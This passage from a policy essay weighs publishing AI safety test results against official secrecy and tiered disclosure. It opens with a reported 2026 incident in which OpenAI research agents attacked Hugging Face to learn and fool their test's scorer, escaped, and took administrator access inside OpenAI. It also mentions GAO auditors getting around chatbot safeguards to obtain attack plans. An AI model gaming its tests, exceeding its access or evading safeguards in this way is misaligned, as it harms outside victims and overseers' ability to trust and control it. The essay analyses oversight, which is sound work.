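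OpenAI took longer to notice. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on July 19 led staff to the agents' activity, they connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its involvement on July 21. The announcement left out a lot, and *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and co-founder John Schulman were pressing for more. Schulman wanted to know whether the lead agent had been aware of the hacking or whether the agents under it had drifted from its aims.

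Hugging Face published a detailed technical account on July 28. OpenAI's report followed on August 26, together with a 91-page report by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI had admitted its part 36 days earlier.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. The accepted story had been that they attacked to steal the answers, but the investigation found that they could already produce them. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged that its columnist had repeated the mistake since July.

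The correction affects what companies should do differently, because guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the agents' motive. In its post from the same day, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver", although it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. A reader with only OpenAI's account could easily have missed the difference.

Readers could also see that OpenAI had missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted an alert from June 27, which staff traced to an improvised message board that the agents were using. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also disclosed that one of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board.

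Other outsiders found practical uses for the disclosures. The software developer Willison (2026) called Hugging Face's account a crash course in modern security. He also noted that the release notes for a program involved in the agents' escape listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, which gave the program's other users a reason to update. Commercial AI models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it advised other companies to have a model ready that they could run themselves.

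The disclosures also gave politicians and lawyers something specific to respond to. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for safety testing and the disclosure of security incidents to be mandatory. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who drew on METR's findings. They want a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. It would have the power to compel evidence, and certain confidential information would be legally protected.

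But the outside investigation was much narrower than a crash investigation. OpenAI set its scope, and the researchers mostly studied a single week. They did not examine the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network after July 13, which included gaining administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it let the researchers publish only 30 of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions because they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

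The public may have learned of the incident only because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had its own users to warn, and it warned them before OpenAI knew it was to blame. Nobody outside OpenAI could have announced the activity its staff had seen in May. The public heard about that activity in August, when OpenAI employees described it at a security conference (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

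Toner (2026), writing in Fortune, wants stronger rules. She wrote that no existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public or even a government body. She suggests that companies run their pre-release tests every few months on the best models they use internally.

But publication might not have prevented the attack. The staff who saw the June alert had the relevant facts and misjudged them. Outsiders might have judged better, but the main attack began to take shape on July 8, so OpenAI would have had to publish within about ten days.

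### When the conclusion alone helps an attacker

Supporters can usually answer worries about misuse by proposing to publish the conclusion and withhold the method, but this does not work when the conclusion alone would help an attacker. Suppose testers find that model M can take over any plant that runs a particular brand of control software. Attackers would learn from this finding that the software has a serious flaw and that M can find it. This would save them work even if no commands were published, because people who hunt for flaws can spend weeks on software without finding any.

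The Next Web considers a similar objection, that publishing the US review rules would show adversaries what the government does and doesn't check. It replies that the government can reveal who conducts the review, and on what timetable, without revealing the contents of the tests. This is a good reply to the objection about rules, but it doesn't help with M.

METR responds by allowing some delay. It compares AI capabilities to zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the maker. Someone who discovers a zero-day can disclose it responsibly without announcing it at once, and METR thinks the same may be true of a dangerous capability. It concedes that keeping a capability secret provides "some degree of security through obscurity". Under this approach, M's developer would tell the software's maker and the water companies, wait for the repair, and then publish. On Luban's reading,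 Kant's test permits this delay because the people who would exploit early publication have no moral justification for doing so.

Delaying publication until a flaw is repaired depends on someone being able to repair it. Some plants might keep using the old software for years, and if the finding concerned a biological weapon, there might be nothing to repair. The delay could then become permanent, and the developer, who may have a commercial interest in silence, would decide when it ended. Supporters of publication also disagree about timing. Wildeford wants companies to disclose new capabilities soon after noticing them, so that the public has longer to prepare. A fixed deadline that only someone outside the company could extend would help, though the public would have to trust that person for as long as the extension lasted.

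It also matters whether M is on sale. Before release, only insiders can repeat the testers' experiment, so hiding the conclusion keeps useful information from attackers. After release, anyone with an account can try M against the same software, subject to any safeguards the developer has added, and the water companies may be the last to learn of the risk. Supporters therefore have a stronger answer for models that people already use than for unreleased ones, such as the internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

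## The case for keeping findings secret under official oversight

A developer that delays publishing a dangerous finding may have a commercial reason to keep delaying. Some people conclude that officials should hold such findings and decide what to release, while legislators, judges, inspectors and auditors check those officials on the public's behalf. This checking is called proxy oversight.

### Security reasons for secrecy

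A published finding can guide attackers before anyone has built a defence. Published tests of hacking ability could give malicious actors "a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems", according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Hickok (2026), who criticises Executive Order 14409 in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that Britain's AISI had tested 16 models but could not release all the results, because they often contain sensitive material.

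Security officials also worry about facts that look harmless on their own. In a 1980 case, the CIA refused to tell the activist Morton Halperin what it had paid certain private lawyers, arguing that a trained analyst could estimate the size of a covert operation from its legal bill. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books finds this implausible, and it may have been in 1980, but AI makes it easier to combine scattered facts. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026 and got each to produce a feasible plan for an attack. The information wasn't new, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, but the chatbots put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. An attacker could presumably use them to combine scraps of published test results too.

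Tests also become less useful once developers can see them. Suppose a test has 100 hacking problems, 40 of which are online, and Model M can solve 30 percent of problems it has never seen. If M's training data happened to include the answers to those 40, M would score about 58 and look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. If the developer trained M to fail those 40, M would score about 18 and look safer than it is. Keeping the questions secret prevents both errors. Testers could still publish the scores, along with a few sample questions so that outsiders can judge the questions' quality. Publishing the threshold for safeguards also carries some risk, because a developer who knows that 5 successes in 20 attempts trigger them could adjust M until it scores 4.

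Another argument is that companies share more when the government promises confidentiality. The US review is voluntary, and the order subjects the government's access to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Companies would be unlikely to answer in detail if competitors could read the replies.

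This is a better argument for protecting a company's designs than for hiding its test results. OpenAI let American and British testers examine o1 in 2024, and the testers published scores. The government also needs less cooperation once a model is on sale. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the "covered frontier model" label, which the NSA assigns "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

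Rival states read what the United States and Britain publish. Their intelligence services could conclude from a detailed list of M's abilities that M is worth stealing, and a list of failed tests could show them where American models are weak. Secrecy helps only if the government can protect the information. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

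The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules of the review than for the findings. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that defenders of the unpublished framework cited national security and said the document was still evolving. But agencies often publish draft rules because they expect to change them. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

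### The H5N1 bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

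In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the general conclusions but cut the details that would let someone repeat the work. The request was not binding, but the journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists and health agencies that needed them.

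Officials didn't find a way to share the details privately in time. Export-control law made it hard to send them abroad privately, and the Freedom of Information Act made it hard for the government to hold them without risking their release. Fouchier's team revised its paper to make clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help people who monitor flu in birds. In March 2012 it reversed its position and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

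Supporters of publication could point out that cutting the details had proved impractical and that they were useful to defenders. Supporters of secrecy could reply that a panel made up largely of scientists, who normally favour publication, had first wanted to withhold the details, and that a third of those voting on Fouchier's paper still did. They also concluded that review should start long before a paper reaches a journal. On March 29, 2012, the US government adopted a policy requiring agencies to review certain dangerous research they were funding.

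The case is a better precedent for keeping methods secret than for keeping everything secret. The board announced its request, so people who had never seen the mutations could debate whether to publish them. Its members were outsiders who had read the full papers, whereas Executive Order 14409 leaves the decision about an AI model to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. The practical obstacles might also be smaller for M, because its developer could send the attack method to one software maker, which could repair the flaw, while nobody could repair the human immune system.

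### Why supporters consider this democratic

Voters cannot read every government file, even when the files are public. They elect representatives to do it for them, and can remove a legislator who sees risk findings about a consumer AI product in a closed session and asks nothing about them. As Mokrosinska argued, citizens who authorise representatives to act for them also authorise them to keep some secrets.

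This view has a long history in the United States. The political theorist Rahul Sagar found that leading eighteenth-century thinkers took secrecy in statecraft for granted, and the framers of the Constitution met behind closed doors. In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar (2013) therefore asks how to make sure that officials use secrecy only for national security, and spends little time on whether a democracy may have secrets. Ensuring proper use is difficult because no one can check for abuse without seeing the secrets.

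When Sagar was a student at Oxford researching India's nuclear programme, a senior Indian official told him that everything he needed to know was in a folder the official could not show him, according to *Keeping Secrets* (Noden, 2016).

Judges can demand to see secret files, but Sagar thinks they are badly placed to estimate the harm of disclosing them. The judge in the Halperin case sided with the CIA because a court without expertise "must give substantial weight to agency statements". Sagar doesn't think that pushing judges to weigh the costs and benefits of disclosure would help. Manosevitz explains in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review in the CIA's own journal, that this would draw the courts into politics, when people turn to them because they are supposed to be impartial.

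Legislators know mostly what the executive tells them. Members briefed on a secret programme cannot lawfully reveal it or investigate it in public unless something else brings it to light. One proposed reform would let a small group in Congress see everything. Sagar objects that the public would then suspect the group, because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view". Elections don't solve the problem either. According to the New Statesman's (2013) summary of his argument, a new government has reason to keep its predecessor's secrets because exposing abuses leads to demands for oversight that would bind the new government too.

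Nobody elected leakers or the journalists who publish their material to decide which secrets the country keeps, and Sagar calls it a form of usurpation when they do, even though they find abuses that Congress then investigates well. He would excuse an official who breaks the law to reveal a secret only if the disclosure reveals real wrongdoing, rests on clear evidence and avoids disproportionate harm to security. The official must also try less drastic means first and disclose their identity so that the public can judge their motives. Officials who identify themselves risk retaliation, which Sagar treats as a problem in its own right, so many prefer to leak anonymously or say nothing.

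Manosevitz defends Sagar against the complaint that his book offers few solutions, arguing that most proposed reforms would make oversight worse or add layers to it. Sagar became more sympathetic to security officials after years of interviewing them, and he told Noden that what outsiders take for wrongdoing may be one move in "a very complicated game". Supporters of official secrecy can cite this remark, but they must also answer his conclusion that courts and legislatures, the overseers with the best democratic credentials, are poor at discovering abuses by themselves.

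### What the proxies have done since June 2026

Outsiders would have trouble seeing proxy oversight of AI test results even if it were working well, because a closed briefing may leave no public trace. There is still some evidence of what each proxy has tried.

The president must by law keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities. The committees can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and help set the NSA's budget. The president's duty may not cover all of the new reviews, because testing a commercial chatbot does not clearly count as an intelligence activity.

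On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration. They asked how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The committee had probably not heard much about these decisions by then, since Warner was asking in a letter who would make them, but the framework was only days old.

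Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, later asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). In October, two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). These letters concern policy rather than the results for any particular model, and senators cannot compel an answer by letter. There is no public evidence that either intelligence committee has examined a test result from the new system.

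Most large agencies, including the NSA, have an inspector general who can read the agency's records, interview its staff and report problems to Congress. In principle, this makes inspectors general well suited to AI reviews, because they could check whether testers applied the same threshold to every company without revealing the threshold. But they depend on the executive for their jobs, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. No inspector general appears to have published a review of AI testing under the order.

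The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can audit most federal programmes, although it and the intelligence agencies have long disagreed about how far its powers extend to them. Its chatbot tests are the most substantial work by any of the proxies so far. GAO produced its own results at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, but did not examine the government's secret results.

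GAO's staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Two of the chatbots gave information for building and detonating a bomb, and the other two gave plans for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Getting each result took less than 12 hours. All four chatbots had safeguards that resisted at some point, but GAO got around them with common techniques. Outside experts then confirmed that the plans were viable.

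GAO published its conclusions but withheld its prompts, the recipes and the name of the chatbot that produced each plan, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Withholding the prompts and recipes is easy to defend, but the decision to withhold the names is harder to judge. Users can't tell which chatbot produced which plan, but GAO tested each chatbot only once, so names might have encouraged a comparison that the evidence couldn't support. GAO ran the tests in the spring and the public heard about them on November 18, by which time all four companies said their products had improved.

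A judge can order an agency to release records. Protect Democracy's lawsuit, which concerns the framework rather than any test results, has so far produced only heavily redacted pages and a refusal. Courts may also have to review decisions that rest on classified evidence, which raises further problems.

Whistleblowers at intelligence agencies can take some classified complaints to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees. They can also go to the press, at the risk of prosecution. Since June, leaks have covered the framework's contents, the halt to published test reports and, in the story carried by ABC News, informal reporting to the White House. None of them included the result of a secret test.

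They would also do badly by Sagar's standard, because the sources were anonymous and mostly revealed questionable policy rather than clear wrongdoing. A tester who thought 20 attempts were far too few for M would face the same difficulty. Releasing M on that evidence might be a serious mistake, but it would not be an abuse of power, so Sagar's conditions would not excuse a leak. Bad science may be a more common problem in AI testing than crime, and whistleblowers are less well placed to expose it.

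### When proxies depend on the executive

The main objection to proxy oversight is that the executive controls most of what the proxies see. Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Committees can still ask about tests, but only those they know took place.

Even a proxy with full access to the documents can depend on officials for other information. Michael Osterholm, a member of the H5N1 board who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the board's March meeting to produce the reversal. The other board members had little means of checking whether he was right.

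Supporters of proxy oversight reasonably reply that the public depends on the executive for information too. AISI chooses which scores to publish, but a committee with subpoena power can demand the rest. Publication alone would therefore not remove the dependence, and might leave people with less information than a determined legislator could get in private.

Congress could also make the proxies less dependent by requiring by law regular reports on every model tested, with a deadline and a classified annex. The senators' August letter already asked for one answer in that form. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that Congress has to set testing standards and a clear structure of accountability, especially because the order divides responsibility for testing among three agencies. An inspector general or the GAO could then compare the reports with the agencies' files.

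This reply relies on powers that Congress has not visibly used. That may be partly because most of the senators who wrote letters belonged to the minority party, which normally cannot issue subpoenas by itself. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and FedScoop expects Hassan to lead the Senate's homeland security committee. That will be a fairer test of proxy oversight, although Sagar would not expect legislators to find much unless someone tips them off.

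GAO's tests suggest that auditors can open an account with a chatbot and test it without asking the executive or the developer for anything, which is rarely possible with weapons. But they still need someone to give them access to models that are under government review before release.

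## The case for publishing rules and conclusions while withholding hazardous detail

Supporters of tiered disclosure, the middle position, want developers to publish rules and conclusions but limit hazardous detail to vetted readers. They favour this because an auditor checking a developer's tests needs more detail than a voter does, and an engineer repairing a flaw needs more than either.

They reason from what each reader can do with the information. A voter arguing about Model M's threshold and a water company checking its defences have little use for the commands M typed, so withholding those commands does very little harm to public debate.

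Many people on the other two sides already accept part of the middle position. METR and the Cato Institute would keep some dangerous detail secret, and Neil Chilson would publish how the American review works even if its benchmark stayed classified. The middle position differs mainly in its default, under which a developer would publish the threshold, the conclusion and the release decision for every model and would have to justify anything it left out. Under proxy oversight, by contrast, officials who hold findings need not publish a conclusion. Legislators would also publicly set the rules for what developers may leave out, as second-order publicity requires.

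The plan to cut the methods from the bird flu papers failed partly because officials had no workable way to share those methods privately. Tiered disclosure therefore needs a private way to share hazardous details, as well as permission to leave them out of the public version.

### What the state laws and the EU Code require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

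The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If M needed a human hacker's guidance to attack a water plant, the developer might not have to report the finding under any of the three laws.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, tests for dangerous abilities and chooses safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. All of this can appear in a safety report. An earlier draft would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires only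 a summary of the results, although a summary that hid a crossed threshold might violate its ban on misleading statements.

New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's law but also lets the responsible state office consider further reporting and publication requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028.

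The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms from such models. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on systemic risk.

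Under that chapter, a developer gives the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must also write a Model Report that justifies the decision to proceed and gives all the test results needed to understand the risks. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The public gets only high-level summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and signatories don't have to publish these for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

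| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results for each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report each year | High-level summaries of the framework and Model Report, with exceptions |
| Authority only | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of models, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York | Unredacted framework; detailed Model Report |
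| What the developer may cut from the public version | Trade secrets; details that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Same | Same | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Who decides on the cuts | The developer, which must describe and justify them and keep the original for five years | Same | Same, but an auditor sees the originals | The developer, but the AI Office sees the detailed version |
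| Can a records request reach the confidential part? | No, the filings are exempt | No | No | The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect it |

Authorities in California and New York receive no more detail about the test results for a model on sale than the public does. The confidential filings they receive cover incidents and the developer's internal use of its models. Anything cut from a published report stays with the developer, which is a private company and so isn't subject to public records laws. EU law gives regulators a more detailed version than the public sees, but it promises the public less than the two states' laws do.

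In New York, too, the original bill would have let state officials see unredacted safety protocols on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended law drops that right, but it names sending frameworks to the state office as something future regulations could require.

### Results before and after safeguards

A published conclusion can be true and still mislead. If an AI model refuses every request to help attack a water plant, its developer can report that the model does not assist with such attacks. But the model might still help anyone who bypasses its safeguards, as GAO's testers did with four popular chatbots.

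*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers report two sets of results. Results from a version of the model that refuses nothing show what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, and results from the version on sale show how well the safeguards work.

Each pair of results points to a different decision. A model that lacks the dangerous ability and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release, even for download. If it lacks the ability but complies with the requests, the developer may still be able to release it but should fix the safeguards before building a more capable successor. A model that has the ability but reliably refuses might be safe to offer through a controlled service, provided nobody steals it. If it has the ability and also complies, the developer should not release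 it until the safeguards work.

Bowen and Dombrowski's team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tried the method on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These questions are mild enough that the models almost never refuse them. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and used another model to grade the answers.

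| Model | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Reporting only knowledge would have made o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, while reporting only refusals would have made o1 look as safe as Gemini. The team's later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), sets illustrative limits of 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance. Under those limits, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, while o1 was suitable for controlled access if OpenAI kept the model itself secure. The other two models passed both tests.

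The conclusion depends heavily on the limits, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. If they had set the knowledge limit at 80 percent, all four models might have been acceptable for release. The compliance test was also small. A model that complied with 5 of 39 requests could plausibly have a true rate from about 6 to 27 percent, a range that includes the 20 percent limit. A reader who saw only "passed" would not know about either problem, so the case study also supports publishing thresholds and sample sizes.

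One objection is that a single good result should be enough. If a model cannot attack a water plant, it hardly matters whether it would agree to try. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal results show whether the safeguards will be good enough for the model's successor, which may have the ability. Another objection is that a version that refuses nothing would be worth stealing, and some developers would have to make one for the tests. The researchers answer that developers can restrict access to it, although this would only reduce the danger.

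None of the three state laws requires both sets of results. The EU Code requires companies to compare the risks with and without safeguards, but the comparison goes in the Model Report, which only the AI Office is sure to see. Under FAR.AI's modest proposal for public disclosure, companies would at least announce whether a model had crossed each threshold. Where publishing more would be dangerous, they would give the full results to a government institute, which would write the public summary.

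### What independent auditors could see

The Illinois audit is the clearest legal example of an outsider seeing what the public cannot. The auditor has a right to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

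Even the state gets only the redacted copy. But the law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally. California's SB 53 does not require an audit. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. In M's case, the auditor could confirm that the developer applied its rule of 5 successes in 20 attempts, but would not have to consider whether 5 was too many or whether the test was any good. Judging the test requires access to the model.

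Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators:

- **Level 1.** Evaluators can query the model and read its outputs and reasoning. They can use a version without safeguards and switch off the filters. They get basic information about its training and at least 20 business days. With this access, they could repeat the water-plant test on M many more than 20 times.
- **Level 2.** They can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers, and they get a detailed description of the developer's test methods. They could train M on plant-control software to find out whether it has a hidden ability that the original test missed.
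- **Level 3.** They can also examine the model's internal workings and read the developer's full test reports and transcripts. This might reveal whether M was deliberately underperforming.

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. Charnock's team reads level 1 as the minimum and thinks companies could already offer level 2. Outside evaluators had not tried level 3 on a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026.

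Giving evaluators more access means more information could leak. They could work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities, or accidentally carry one company's know-how to another. The paper suggests remote access that keeps the model on the company's servers, temporary accounts, logs of who opened what, and supervised rooms for reading documents. Other industries routinely use such measures, and the public has long been able to see some American chemical-plant data only in reading rooms.

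These measures protect secrets, but they also limit what evaluators can tell everyone else. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful to an evaluator, but readers of METR's report have to trust OpenAI's word as passed on by METR.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose M's developer tested a version without safeguards, which took over the simulated plant in 3 of 20 attempts, and then the version for sale, which failed all 20 times. The public summary might read:

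> The developer tested whether M could attack the software that controls water-treatment plants. Its rule requires more safeguards before release if M succeeds in 5 or more of 20 attempts. M succeeded in 3 attempts without safeguards and in none with them. Last year's model never succeeded. The tests took five days and are too small to show that M's true success rate is below the threshold. The developer released M on May 4. This summary omits the name of the affected software and the method of attack because the software's maker has not yet fixed the flaw. The regulator will review the omission by August 3. Plant operators can ask the regulator whether they are affected.

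The caution about sample size matters because three successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 5 to 36 percent, and even 20 straight failures are compatible with a rate of about 14 percent.

The authority's version would add what an official needs to judge the decision:

- the name of the software and an estimate of how many plants use it
- the reasons for setting the threshold at 5, and any disagreement among the testers
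- the design of the simulated plant, and how hard the testers tried to make M succeed
- random samples from the 40 attempts, with the attack commands removed
- each omission from the public summary, with the full reason for it

The restricted annex would contain a description of the flaw, the commands and complete records of the three successful attacks. The software's maker would receive the annex at once. A few officials and an outside evaluator could read it in a secure room, and a log would record each visit. Once the maker had repaired the flaw and the plants had installed the update, the regulator would decide how much of the annex to publish.

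Under SB 53, the developer could publish a much vaguer summary than this one and would not have to send the state a fuller version. The AI Office would probably get more than the authority's version, because the EU Code also requires records of any test runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. For M, those would be the three successful attacks, so the office would need to protect the material in the annex as carefully as the developer does.

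### When the developer chooses the cuts

A developer might label an embarrassing result a trade secret. The state laws allow only necessary redactions, and the developer must explain them "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer can therefore cite those same concerns to shorten the explanation. It might say only that it removed a paragraph "for public safety", and readers could not tell whether the paragraph contained an attack method or a bad score.

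Supporters can point out that an attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties if it fails to publish a compliant document or makes a materially misleading statement. The developer must also keep the original for five years, so the evidence should still exist. But the New York and Illinois laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. More importantly, an attorney general who has never seen the original has little reason to suspect that the published version is misleading.

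The EU Code handles findings made by outsiders better. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as respecting users' data and following the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the finding would materially increase the risk. The developer apparently still decides first whether a case is exceptional, but the evaluator already knows the finding and can dispute that decision.

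FAR.AI suggests that a government institute write the summary. This would take the choice of what to leave out away from the developer and give it to officials, who may have their own reasons for silence, as the American government's handling of its review framework suggests. It might be safer for the developer to write the summary and file both the full and summary versions, with a regulator able to order publication of anything the developer cut without good reason.

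### When readers cannot check the summary

Readers of M's summary can work out the uncertainty in "3 of 20", but they cannot tell whether the simulated plant resembled a real one. If the simulated plant was much harder to attack than a real one, the low score would be falsely reassuring.

An outside evaluator who repeated the test could say so publicly without revealing the method. This helps most when the evaluator is independent, which the Illinois rules only partly ensure because the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year may be reluctant to find a serious problem. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors at random and billing the developer.

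Outsiders can also test a model that is already on sale. They could ask M to attack a different simulated plant and compare the results with the published score. But they would be testing the version with safeguards, so if M failed, that might show only that the safeguards worked. The public depends on people with privileged access for the more worrying score, which comes from the version without safeguards.

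### When the conclusion gives away the method

An attacker could learn a lot from the conclusions of some findings alone. A developer can usually address this by being less specific. M's summary mentions water-plant software without naming the product. For a biological finding, the developer might announce only that a model had crossed its threshold, leaving out the pathogen and the step at which the model helped.

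A summary vague enough to be of little use to an attacker may also be of little use to a voter. Sometimes even a vague description identifies the product, as "water-plant software" would if nearly every water plant in a country bought its control software from the same company. The developer would then have to describe the target as "industrial software", and a water company reading the summary might not realise that it was about water plants.

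The regulator could contact the water companies privately. The developer could also delay publishing its conclusion but keep the secret shallow by announcing that it had tested M on industrial software, that it was withholding the result, and when the regulator would next review that decision. The public still could not judge the release while M was on sale, so if even a vague conclusion was unsafe to publish, the developer would have a reason to delay M's release until the maker had repaired the flaw.

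## How AI compares with weapons, reactors, chemical plants and software flaws

Democracies kept secrets about dangerous technology long before AI chatbots existed. The public also used some older technology, private companies profited from it, and some of the risk fell on people who never chose it. People who think secrecy about AI is worse usually cite these same features. To compare the cases, we can ask who faces the risk, who chose it, who owns the technology, whether outsiders can test it, what the secrecy protects, and who checks the people keeping the secret.

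### Nuclear weapons

Most information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be, but American law treats nuclear information as secret until officials decide otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* explains that, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, this rule covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Such information is called "born classified" because even an engineer's sketch of a new bomb component is secret before any official sees it.

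Officials have read the rule to cover what private citizens work out for themselves, although the courts have never settled whether it can. Around 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations studied the rule together with secrecy about inventions and public research on cryptography. The question of whether a government may suppress knowledge it did not produce therefore predates AI.

Under 42 U.S.C. § 2162, officials must keep the nuclear data under continuous review and release what they can publish without undue risk. The data stay secret if officials do nothing, whereas Model M's test result stays unclassified unless the government classifies it.

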